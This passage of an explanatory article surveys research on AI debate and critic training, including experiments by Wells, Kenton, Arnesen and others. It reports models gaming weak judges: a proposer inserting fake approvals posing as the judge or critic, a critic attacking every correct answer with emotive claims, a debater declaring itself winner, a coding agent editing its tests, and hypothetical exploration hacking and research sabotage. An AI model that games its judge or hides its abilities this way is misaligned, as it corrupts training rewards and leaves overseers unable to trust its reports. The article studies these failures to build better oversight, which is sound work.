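Selecting stronger critiques or rebuttals made no measurable difference to proposer accuracy overall. An ordinary prompted critic seemed to provide nearly all the benefit. When rebuttals were included and selection among answers was strong, selecting critiques appeared to help slightly on LiveCodeBench, but this could have been due to chance. Under strong selection, the result depends on only a few of the critiques, so the estimates are noisier at the settings where an effect might be largest, and a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

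The effect also varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. Selecting stronger critiques helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, mainly when the best critics could find a small input on which the program failed. In one of these questions, the program had to calculate how many moves, on average, a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. Sonnet had guessed a formula that matched the sample answer but gives 6 for a star with two arms of one point each. The right answer is 5, because the walker takes one move to reach the first tip, one to return to the centre, and an average of three more to reach the other tip.

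A weak critic calculated 6 for this case and concluded that the formula worked there. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic calculated 4 and called the case a definitive counterexample, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero. The stronger critic was right that the formula failed on this input, but 4 was also the wrong value. Because the judge was limited to one word, it had no opportunity to work out the value, so this success is better evidence that a specific objection is persuasive than that the judge can check one.

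On another question, selecting stronger critiques lowered accuracy. The program was wrong, but even the strongest critics could not find an input that exposed the error. One announced a "concrete failing case", worked through it and found that the program handled it correctly. When no critic can find real evidence, selection can favour critiques that merely sound damaging.

In a follow-up comment on the post, a researcher separated the effects of choosing the strongest critique and averaging over several. Averaging had a large effect, but choosing the strongest added very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. The "unselected" critic in the main results had a considerable advantage over a single critique because each answer's score was an average over 50 critiques. In the example of the two room programs, one critique drawn at random would often miss the bug and leave the faulty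 program with the higher score.

*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports similar results from a version of the image experiment in which the agents' choices of squares ranged from random to the best available for their side. With a judge that did not learn, debate at full strength produced answers between 4.8% and 22.9% more accurate than consultancy's, but at most 2.9% more accurate than those from a consultant that used random squares. That consultant's answers were about as accurate as those from averaging the judge's opinion over many random views. The opposing debater mainly prevented the loss of accuracy that a persuasive consultant would have caused, and added little to what averaging could achieve.

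### What selection leaves out

A debate protocol that fails with best-of-N may still work in training, although Arcadia's researchers consider success with best-of-N necessary (but not sufficient). The AI critics they tested wrote without hidden reasoning, so they often claimed several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them by then. Training with private reasoning could teach a critic to search first and state only the objection that held up, which might make it useful even if it adds little under best-of-10.

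Training could also create problems that best-of-N selection cannot reveal, because best-of-N treats each question separately and can only choose from outputs the model already produces. A trained model can learn a habit that persuades the judge across thousands of questions, such as claiming to have tested every edge case. The proposer may also learn to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia's researchers suggest that stronger critics might begin to matter at that point, which their experiments did not reach. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic together with the proposer and concluded that debate's main benefit emerges during training.

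## Training AI systems to win debates

Best-of-N selection leaves a model unchanged, whereas debate training uses the judge's verdicts to adjust it.

### One training step

Suppose the company trains a model on tasks like the room program. The model first plays Alice and writes a program, then plays Bob, with a different prompt, and writes a critique. In the version Kenton and colleagues used in 2026, the judge votes eight times on whether the program is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r, so Bob can gain only what Alice loses. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

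A reward of 0.75 means little by itself, because the task might be so easy that most programs would earn more. The training procedure therefore compares several outputs written in the same situation. Kenton and colleagues pick a turn at random and have the model write several versions of it, keeping everything before it fixed. If they pick Bob's turn, Alice's program stays the same while the critiques vary. In one version, Bob might criticize the variable names, and Alice still gets six votes. In another, he might cite the two back-to-back meetings, and Alice gets only one vote. Bob's rewards are 0.25 and 0.875, so the update makes critiques like the second more likely and those like the first less likely.

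When the procedure picks Alice's turn, it compares her programs in the same way. Roughly half of each batch trains Alice and the rest trains Bob, but both update the same model. The judge is frozen, meaning its weights never change. The reward doesn't depend on the true answers, which researchers use only to measure progress.

In principle, each role pushes the other to improve. Once Bob reliably finds the back-to-back bug, Alice can win only by writing programs without it, and Bob then has to look for subtler errors. Experiments with models that are no longer being trained can't show whether this happens.

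Proposer accuracy is the main measure of success because the trained model will write programs without a critic or judge. Judge accuracy is still worth tracking, since a drop can reveal that a player has learned to exploit the judge.

### Training debaters on assigned answers

The first training experiments tested whether better debaters would make the judge more accurate. They could not measure proposer accuracy, because the researchers told the debaters which answers to defend.

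In 2023, Radhakrishnan, working at Anthropic, trained Claude 2 to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater made a single speech without seeing the other's. The reward was zero-sum and depended on how strongly the judge preferred one answer to the other. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to the training questions.

The debaters became more persuasive, and over 50 training steps the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge that trained on the same questions but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first had apparently become better at assessing arguments. The first judge's figures average over debaters of different strengths. It was not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, and Radhakrishnan thought this was probably due to the limits of the models available at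 the time. When one debater was stronger than the other, accuracy depended heavily on which one was defending the truth.

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues reported the first clear gain from training debaters, also using stories hidden from the judge. Their debater was a version of Llama 3 8B that could read a whole story, and each debate had two turns. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human judges' verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the wrong answer in half the cases.

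In early tests, the judge had also been easy to trick. A debater defending the wrong answer could raise the error rate by 10 points just by naming itself the winner at the end of its speech, in the format of the judge's verdict. The trick stopped working after the fine-tuning. If debaters had been trained with the original judge, they might well have learned to use it.

Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two outputs written for the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. Standard DPO records only which output was better. Their version also takes into account how much better it was, by setting a target probability that the first speech beats the second:

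P = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the judge's expected confidence in the debater's side after each speech, and γ is a constant, set to 7 for debate. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If r₁ and r₂ are 0.8 and 0.6, the target is about 80%. If they are 0.61 and 0.60, the target is about 52%, so the model learns little from a difference that may be noise.

To estimate these rewards, the model wrote two versions of its opening speech, continued the debate from each, and wrote two versions of its second speech in each continuation. The reward for an opening was the judge's average confidence at the end of the two debates that followed it. Waiting until the end matters because an opening can sound strong and still leave the debater with nothing to add once the opponent has replied.

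Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became more convincing. The judge accepted their answers 36% of the time before DPO and about half the time afterwards, but its accuracy in consultancy did not measurably change.

By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had at the start, while consultants quoted about 70% less, although this decline was barely significant. Almost all the quotations in the consultants' second speeches repeated ones from the first. Arnesen and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, which had not been used in training, as a judge. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had probably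 learned more tricks that worked specifically on the original judge.

### What an opponent contributes

The judge scored only two points higher after debate than after double consultancy, which allows no refutation. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that either the debaters were not really refuting each other or the judge was not learning anything from their refutations. They found what looked like refutation in some transcripts, but little sign that it affected the verdict.

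An opponent may still have helped by changing what the debaters learned. A consultant can earn a high reward for a confident claim with no evidence. A debater who makes the same claim earns less, because it looks weaker beside an opposing speech full of quotations. If this explanation is right, training against an opponent could improve a model's speeches even if the judge ignored every rebuttal. That would be useful to a developer who plans to discard the opponent after training.

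Earlier in the project, the same researchers had found no such advantage. They compared 16 debaters, based on Llama 2 and Mixtral models, in debates with one speech per side. Judges were more accurate with stronger debaters, but the trend was nearly identical in the double consultancy baseline, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.38). The researchers were not surprised, because debaters who speak only once cannot respond to each other, and they expected longer debates to show a benefit.

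In the final study, judges were more accurate when the models were more skilled in debate, but not in double consultancy. The second turn probably wasn't the reason, since judges were equally accurate with models trained for single-turn debates. How the models came to differ in skill may matter more. In the early comparison, the debaters differed mainly in their underlying model, their fine-tuning data and the strength of best-of-N selection, and only one of the four models had gone through DPO. In the final study, the differences came from DPO training, so an opponent had more chance to influence what the stronger debaters learned.

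### Critics that attack every answer

In 2026, Wells and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer, so they could measure whether training improved the answers. They used the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In a second set of runs, the same Qwen model was also the judge.

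The study compared four ways of training the proposer. One was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check against the true answer provides the reward.

| Training method | Speeches | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Answer | Judge |
| Short debate | Answer, critique | Judge |
| Long debate | Answer, critique, proposer's reply, critic's final speech | Judge |
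| RLVR | Answer | True answer |

Wells and colleagues expected RLVR to do best, because its reward is always correct, and consultancy to do worst. They hoped debate would come close to RLVR without using the true answers. They chose the proposer-critic form because two debaters who each proposed a solution often gave essentially the same one, then agreed or argued about minor details.

Every training step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250. Proposer accuracy on new questions rose under all four methods. With the Llama judge, final accuracy for both lengths of debate was between that of consultancy and RLVR, as the researchers had expected. With the Qwen judge, the methods did not clearly differ. That judge recognised right answers almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could add very little.

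In the long debates with the Llama judge, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by repeatedly calling it incomplete and short of a proper proof. In the long debates, the critic often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct answers, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

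It may seem odd that the answers kept improving while the verdicts got worse. Wells and colleagues suggest that the proposer still had a reason to give its best answer, even if the judge would probably reject it. The way they calculated the update makes this plausible, because they compared each reward with the average for the same role on the same question. Suppose that Alice writes eight answers, four right and four wrong:

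| | Early in training | After the critic learns to attack everything |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that the judge accepts a right answer | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer | 50% | 5% |
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 57.5% |
| Right answers' average lead over the group's mean reward | 0.20 | 0.075 |

Right answers still receive higher rewards than wrong ones, so the update favours them, though by a smaller margin. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, all eight answers would receive the same reward and Alice would learn nothing from them.

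Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic gains whenever the judge rejects an answer, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these fixes would last or whether the critic would keep learning subtler exploits during training.

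Neither repair is obviously sufficient. Someone has to decide whether an objection is spurious, and if the same weak judge decides, a persuasive critic might win this argument too. Simultaneous final statements would let the proposer prepare for a last attack but not answer it, and the critic would still gain by attacking correct answers. Better prompts are unlikely to be enough either. Wells and colleagues think prompts mainly set the starting point for training, so the prompts' influence may fade, while the reward and the order of speeches affect every training step.

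### How far the mathematics results go

The finding that debate beat consultancy is preliminary. Wells and colleagues used a single random seed for the comparison, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between training runs. They had also spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than those for consultancy, and had told the debaters to seek the truth but did not test the effect of this instruction. They described the results as signs of life and made no claim about which method was better. The finding about the critic's behaviour is more convincing, because the behaviour appeared with both judges and was plain in the transcripts.

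Kenton and colleagues are also concerned that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some of the improvement might therefore have come from learning to finish within the limit, which a weak judge could reward without following the mathematics.

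The experiment also didn't include a run that trained the proposer against a fixed critic, so it can't show whether training the critic helped. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N results, an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one, which suggests that training the critic might not have helped. If the same were true in training, a developer could leave the critic untrained and avoid teaching it to make spurious objections. But training two models against each other was a large part of the original case for debate, as Wells and colleagues acknowledge.

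Researchers have also begun to doubt that the judge should be weaker than the debaters. AI companies seem to consider their newer models at least as aligned as their older ones, so they may prefer to use their most capable model as the judge. In the Qwen runs, debate had no visible advantage with such a judge, but a critic would have more to contribute on problems that even the best judge gets wrong.

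### Training a prover and an estimator

In the prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed, the estimator gives probabilities instead of arguments, so it can't win by attacking a correct answer. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play this game on QuALITY questions. The prover broke a claim about a story into smaller claims, and a stronger model, such as GPT-5-mini, judged the last of them. Both players began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

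Guan and Hou trained the estimator to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it assigns to a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding claims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers.

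Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence from the original model remained almost flat, so training had hardly changed its behaviour. Larger models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, did no better. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator assigned each smaller claim a probability close to 50%, although it had access to the story.

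Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. A game may reward honesty at equilibrium even though models cannot learn to reach that equilibrium. The three problems they identify also worsen one another, since incoherent claims are hard to rule on, unreliable rulings make it harder for the estimator to learn, and a poor estimator gives the prover a noisy reward.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment is too small to support this. In the main run, the prover received an update only every fifth round, for at most 100 rounds, or about 20 updates in total. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and weak supervision of the prover's claims as limitations. Because the prover barely changed, we can't tell what a capable one would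 learn. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem this form of debate was designed to solve.

The results suggest that models need some basic competence before the incentives can work. Guan and Hou recommend first making sure the final rulings are reliable, then training the estimator alone on a set of coherent claims. They would then train the two players together, with the prover changing more slowly than the estimator.

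### What a safety case would need

Even a training run that made both answers and verdicts more accurate would not establish that a model is safe to use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched what else a developer would have to show in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

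The developer would first have to show that training had come close to an equilibrium, with both debaters playing about as well as they could. Rewards that have stopped rising would not prove this, because a model might deliberately avoid trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might know a good counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning about it. The developer would therefore need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that neither debater is passing up much higher rewards.

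Nobody yet knows how to show that a trained debater is not holding back. Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other ideas, keeping one debater, Alice, fixed and training her opponent, Bob, further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. The critics trained by Wells and colleagues illustrate a problem with this test, since Alice's reward can also fall because Bob has learned to fool the judge. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration helps only if the reward is trustworthy.

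Honesty must also be the best strategy for winning debates. This requires a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments from winning and a judge that doesn't make large systematic errors. Random errors should average out over many debates, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Some truths may also be hard to defend in debate. For example, an experienced researcher may correctly sense that an experiment is worth running but be unable to justify it step by step.

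Third, the agent must stay honest after training. It might not if it meets unfamiliar tasks, or if it behaved well only because it was being trained. Buhl and colleagues would therefore continue debate training throughout deployment, subjecting every answer and action to debate and updating the models at regular intervals. This is more demanding than deploying the trained proposer alone.

Finally, the setting has to tolerate some mistakes, because debate training can at best limit how often they happen. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad, the developer should expect about ten bad ones. Buhl and colleagues treat these as if the agent had chosen them to cause as much harm as possible. The argument then works only if successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent is likely to get away with.

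To make this plausible, Buhl and colleagues would confine the agent to an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and reset the data centre after the agent sends back a research paper. A version of the model trained to check papers would then debate the paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. Their sketch also excludes high-stakes uses, in which a few bad actions could be catastrophic and retraining the model afterwards would be too late.

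## Whether debate training reduces reward hacking

Continuing debate training during deployment would do little good if the models gradually learned to fool the judge. This happened in mathematics experiments by Wells and colleagues, and the judge's verdicts got worse as training went on. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that the judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic in the training loop than when it saw only the answer, though they had to keep the critic's speeches short.

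In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues describe a coding agent that discovers it can raise its reward by editing the tests its program is supposed to pass. Besides wasting training, such tricks might teach the agent a general habit of treating any means as acceptable if they succeed often enough. Kenton and colleagues consider preventing this kind of mistake in supervision debate's main contribution to alignment, ahead of training on tasks designed to teach honesty.

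### Training against a weaker judge

The model in training was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The model trained on half of them, and the other half formed a validation set for measuring progress. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

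Kenton and colleagues compared four arrangements. In three of them, a judge saw Alice's answer alone, her answer and Bob's critique, or her answer, Bob's critique and her rebuttal. The first of these is ordinary RLAIF, which puts the judge in the same position as in single-shot consultancy. The fourth arrangement, RLVR, was the only one that trained on the true answers, so it shows roughly what the model could achieve with a reward that is always right.

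### How a falling correlation reveals hacking

A rising reward may simply mean that the answers are getting better. To distinguish improvement from hacking, the researchers also tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. A judge that is always right scores 1, one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

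The table shows three invented sets of 100 answers:

| | Early in training | After Alice learns to fool the judge | After Bob learns to fool the judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 65 of 66 | 7 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 29 of 34 | 1 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

In the second column, Alice's reward rises although fewer of her answers are right. In the third, her reward collapses although her answers are as good as before. The MCC falls in both cases, so it can detect hacking by either player.

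Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the MCC during training. But the MCC could also decline because Alice's remaining mistakes have become harder to spot, even if she hasn't learned any trick. The answer-only runs gave clearer evidence of reward hacking, because her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

### Fake endorsements

The transcripts from those runs clearly show that Alice had learned to add comments to her answers in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers included such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. During training, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

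In one problem, a boss delivers nine letters to a secretary in numerical order, putting each on top of the pile, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would always come first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be finished already, so there are k + 2 possible orders. Adding these up over all 128 possible piles gives the correct answer, 704. Alice followed her wrong count with several invented approvals, including one attributed to Bob that it "sounds right", and the judge accepted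 her answer.

Alice didn't develop this habit with a real critic, although she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The MCC stayed stable for much longer, and her accuracy levelled off instead of falling, as it had in the answer-only runs.

In one debate, Alice had to minimise an expression involving three positive numbers whose product was 1. She calculated that their sum was at least about 3.62 and used that lower limit to get her answer. Bob objected, in fewer than 100 words, that no suitable numbers could reach the limit. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed, because the numbers could reach the limit only if they were all equal, and three equal numbers with a product of 1 add up to 3. Bob had directed the judge to a single claim that it could check, much as debate was meant to work in the original proposal.

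### A slightly higher peak that lasts

| Training arrangement | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---:|
| Answer only | 72.6% |
| Answer and critique | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

Debate raised the peak by about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues express this as a share of the distance between answer-only training and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

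The 45% is a rough estimate because it depends on a single RLVR run. The 95% interval for that run's peak extends down to 75.9%, and if the true peak were that low, debate would have recovered about 65% of the gap.

The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really was higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. A hard problem tends to produce several wrong answers together. If this made the true standard errors twice as large as calculated, the probability would be about 93%. They also pooled three answer-only runs with different random seeds, and four debate runs with different word limits or a different prompt for Bob. The debate runs behaved similarly, which makes the pooling more reasonable, but seven runs are few for detecting a two-point difference.

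The more important finding is that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate, so training for too long did much less damage than it did with answer-only training. A developer would need the true answers to know when to stop answer-only training at its 72.6% peak. On tasks with no answer key, the developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, and would probably miss the peak. The comparison of peaks therefore overstates how well answer-only training would do in practice, because it uses the true answers to choose the stopping point.

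Slower training may account for some of this stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its answer-only value to keep the two-player game stable. None of the three answer-only runs used the lower rate. Only about half of each debate batch trained Alice's answers, so hacking might have started later even if Bob's critiques had been useless. Slower training is a less convincing explanation for the higher peak or for accuracy levelling off.

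To check whether the players were still learning, the researchers matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Alice kept improving against a given Bob until about 40% of the way through training, which is also when her accuracy levelled off. Bob kept improving against a given Alice until about 25%. There was no clear sign that the players were repeatedly abandoning and relearning old strategies. The researchers don't know why debate stopped improving before it reached the level of RLVR.

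### Why tricks spread easily

With RLVR, the reward was much higher on the training problems than on the validation problems, so some of what the model learned did not carry over. The difference was much smaller when a judge supplied the reward. This isn't necessarily good, because a fake endorsement can work on any problem, whereas a method for counting arrangements of letters helps with only a few. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models may therefore learn to persuade a judge in a way that generalises more easily than mathematical skill does, although they don't fully understand the difference. If they are right, a model could learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

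The researchers also tried two ways of making the judge harder to fool without a critic. In one, the judge chose the better of two answers from Alice, on the theory that a right answer would make a wrong one look less plausible. Alice learned to fool the judge even faster. In the other, Alice had to divide her solution into short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary answer-only training. They suspect that the strict format took effort away from the mathematics.

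### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour longer objections, and Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess, though he could still reason privately at any length. With the 150-word limit, he became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

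Bob also has an advantage because he reads Alice's answer before choosing his attack, while she has to write an answer that will withstand whatever he says. The researchers see some value in this because it pushes Alice to be overwhelmingly convincing from the start, but the advantage becomes a problem when Bob can win without finding a mistake.

Even under the limits, Bob tried to sway the judge with bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge had to rule against Alice for a supposedly catastrophic error. Other critiques pointed out steps she had really skipped, or quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Kenton and colleagues tested two prompts for Bob. One told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm right answers, and the other told him to make the strongest case against Alice. Early in training, Bob often conceded that an answer was right, but by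 the end he rarely did under either prompt, because conceding was not rewarded.

The judge resisted some of these attacks. In one debate, Alice had correctly found both values of x for which three logarithms formed a geometric sequence. Bob claimed she had contradicted herself in a special case, but the judge worked through the case and rejected the objection.

Debate's success in these experiments therefore depended on a restriction that has its own drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a critic will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain it. A critic can identify a wrong step in a competition problem within a 150-word limit, but perhaps can't explain a subtle fault in a large program. The right limit would also be hard to choose for a task with no answer key. A developer could see that something was wrong if Bob won every debate, but if Bob won 40%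 of them, the developer couldn't easily tell whether he was finding real errors.

### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

With the standard judge, early experiments found no advantage in letting Alice answer Bob's critique, since the judge was already holding up well. The rebuttal did help after Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem for itself. The MCC held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, next best with a critique alone, and worst with neither, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, her accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched her accuracy with a critique alone under the standard judge.

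This differs from the experiments on finished models, in which later speeches hardly changed the verdict. One likely reason is that training gave Alice more to correct. With the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed. He regularly invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. A rebuttal gave Alice a chance to expose these claims.

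The rebuttals were not carefully argued either. In one debate, Alice had correctly solved a pair of equations, and Bob urged the judge to look closely at her calculus but named no error. She replied that the calculation was standard and his critique baseless, and the judge ruled for her. Many of her other rebuttals used capital letters and accusations, like Bob's critiques. The weakened judge nevertheless paid more attention to the mathematics when it read a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra turns, but admit they had hoped for better behaviour in the later speeches.

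The training procedure could explain some of the difference here too. It trained only one randomly chosen turn per problem, so adding a rebuttal reduced the share of training on Alice's original answers from about a half to about a third, which may have delayed hacking. But this would not easily explain why her accuracy came so close to the level she reached with the standard judge, so the rebuttal probably helped.

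### Instructions to deceive

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the reward could overcome an instruction to behave badly. They told Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. In some runs, they also told Bob to mislead the judge by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones.

At first Alice obeyed, often clumsily. One problem asked for the smallest whole number n such that n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different when rounded down. She found no solution in any of the cases she tried, then answered 1,024. This is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2. The right answer is 4,096. In other solutions, she gave herself away by mentioning that her answer was supposed to be wrong.

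As training continued, Alice stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly. Her peak accuracy was similar to her peak with the normal prompt, and debate still outperformed answer-only training. When both players had deceptive instructions and the judge was weak, Bob kept inventing errors and the judge made worse decisions, but Alice's accuracy still reached roughly its usual peak in debate.

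The researchers think that solving a problem was an easier way to convince the judge than constructing a plausible false solution. Answer-only training also overcame the instruction, so the result reflects the effect of the reward more than that of debate. They describe the test as fairly mild. Training can easily override a prompt because the reward penalises obeying it from the first step. A model that had acquired a deceptive aim of its own might give right answers throughout training, and the aim would never show in its reward.

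### A critic that knows but can't persuade

Bob's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main experiments, possibly because he had reached the limit of his ability to assess solutions. To test this, Kenton and colleagues stopped training Alice and trained Bob alone, using the true answers. When they rewarded him for correctly stating whether her solution was right, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing Alice, he improved only slowly.

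Bob evidently learned to recognise wrong answers more readily than he learned to convince the judge that they were wrong. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to teach him much, or that the judge tended to stick to its first assessment. The two rewards are not directly comparable, so the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty was due to the judge. But it suggests that a more knowledgeable critic might not be enough to close the gap with RLVR. Elasky and colleagues had found that debate helped models that had already been trained when the critic was better than the judge at assessing answers. During training, the judge also has to be responsive enough for the critic to learn which explanations work.

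### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Kenton and colleagues' early experiments used critics that did not learn during training. These runs did about as well as answer-only training or worse, so the researchers concluded that training Bob, the critic, together with Alice is essential. Arcadia Alignment had found in its best-of-N experiments that an ordinary prompted critic provided nearly all the benefit.

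The results may differ because a proposer in training can adapt to a fixed critic, which it can't do under best-of-N selection. If the proposer finds a weakness in the critic, it can exploit that weakness thousands of times.

Research on a different kind of critic supports this explanation. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. A critic commented on each attempt, the agent tried again, and the critic was rewarded according to how much the second attempt improved. When the researchers froze the critic, its comments became less useful as the agent got better. Early in training, the agent made crude mistakes that general advice could fix, but it later failed for subtler reasons. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives a similar reason for updating the critic and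 the model in turn. This evidence is indirect because these critics are rewarded when the model does better, whereas Bob is rewarded when the judge rejects Alice's answer.

The number of critiques may also matter. Suppose a fixed critic notices a particular bug a third of the time. Arcadia Alignment averaged over 50 critiques in the best-of-N experiments, so the average would almost certainly reflect the bug. In the training runs, each of Alice's answers received only one critique, which would miss the bug two times out of three. The judge's eight votes don't help, since all eight follow the same critique. A fixed critic could therefore look adequate under best-of-N and still provide a poor reward in training.

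Training Bob may also have helped Alice directly. Both players were the same model, so every update that improved Bob's critiques also changed the model that wrote Alice's answers. Practice at finding errors might have taught it to avoid them. Freezing the critic removes both that practice and the opponent's ability to adapt, so the experiments can't separate their effects.

Neither side has settled this disagreement. Kenton and colleagues mention their frozen critics only briefly and give no figures, so "essential" is a strong word for a preliminary result. Arcadia Alignment considers its own evidence inconclusive. A critic probably has to adapt at some point in a long training run, but it might not have to adapt continuously. Since Bob stopped improving about a quarter of the way through, one useful test would be to freeze him at that point and train a new Alice against him. If she did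 as well as the original Alice, developers could train a good critic once and reuse it.

### Beyond competition mathematics

Competition problems have a final answer that a program can check, and Kenton and colleagues measured only whether that answer was right. A real flaw in the reasoning therefore didn't settle the dispute, as in the mathematics experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Even after Bob found a flaw, the judge might have to solve the whole problem to decide whether the answer was right.

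Many of the tasks for which developers most need debate, such as open-ended research or choices between competing values, have no agreed final answer. On these tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds good. The researchers did not test such tasks. They suggest doing so with a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as a substitute for the truth, but that model could share blind spots with the models it assessed. The results are also a poor guide to how human judges would perform, because the judge was closely related to the model in training.

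Debate also takes more compute, because it needed more training steps to reach its peak and each debate requires the model to write at least one extra speech. Using one model for both players saves memory, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Separate models would avoid this but require twice the memory. A developer with a reliable automatic check would have no reason to use debate, since RLVR reached higher accuracy without a critic.
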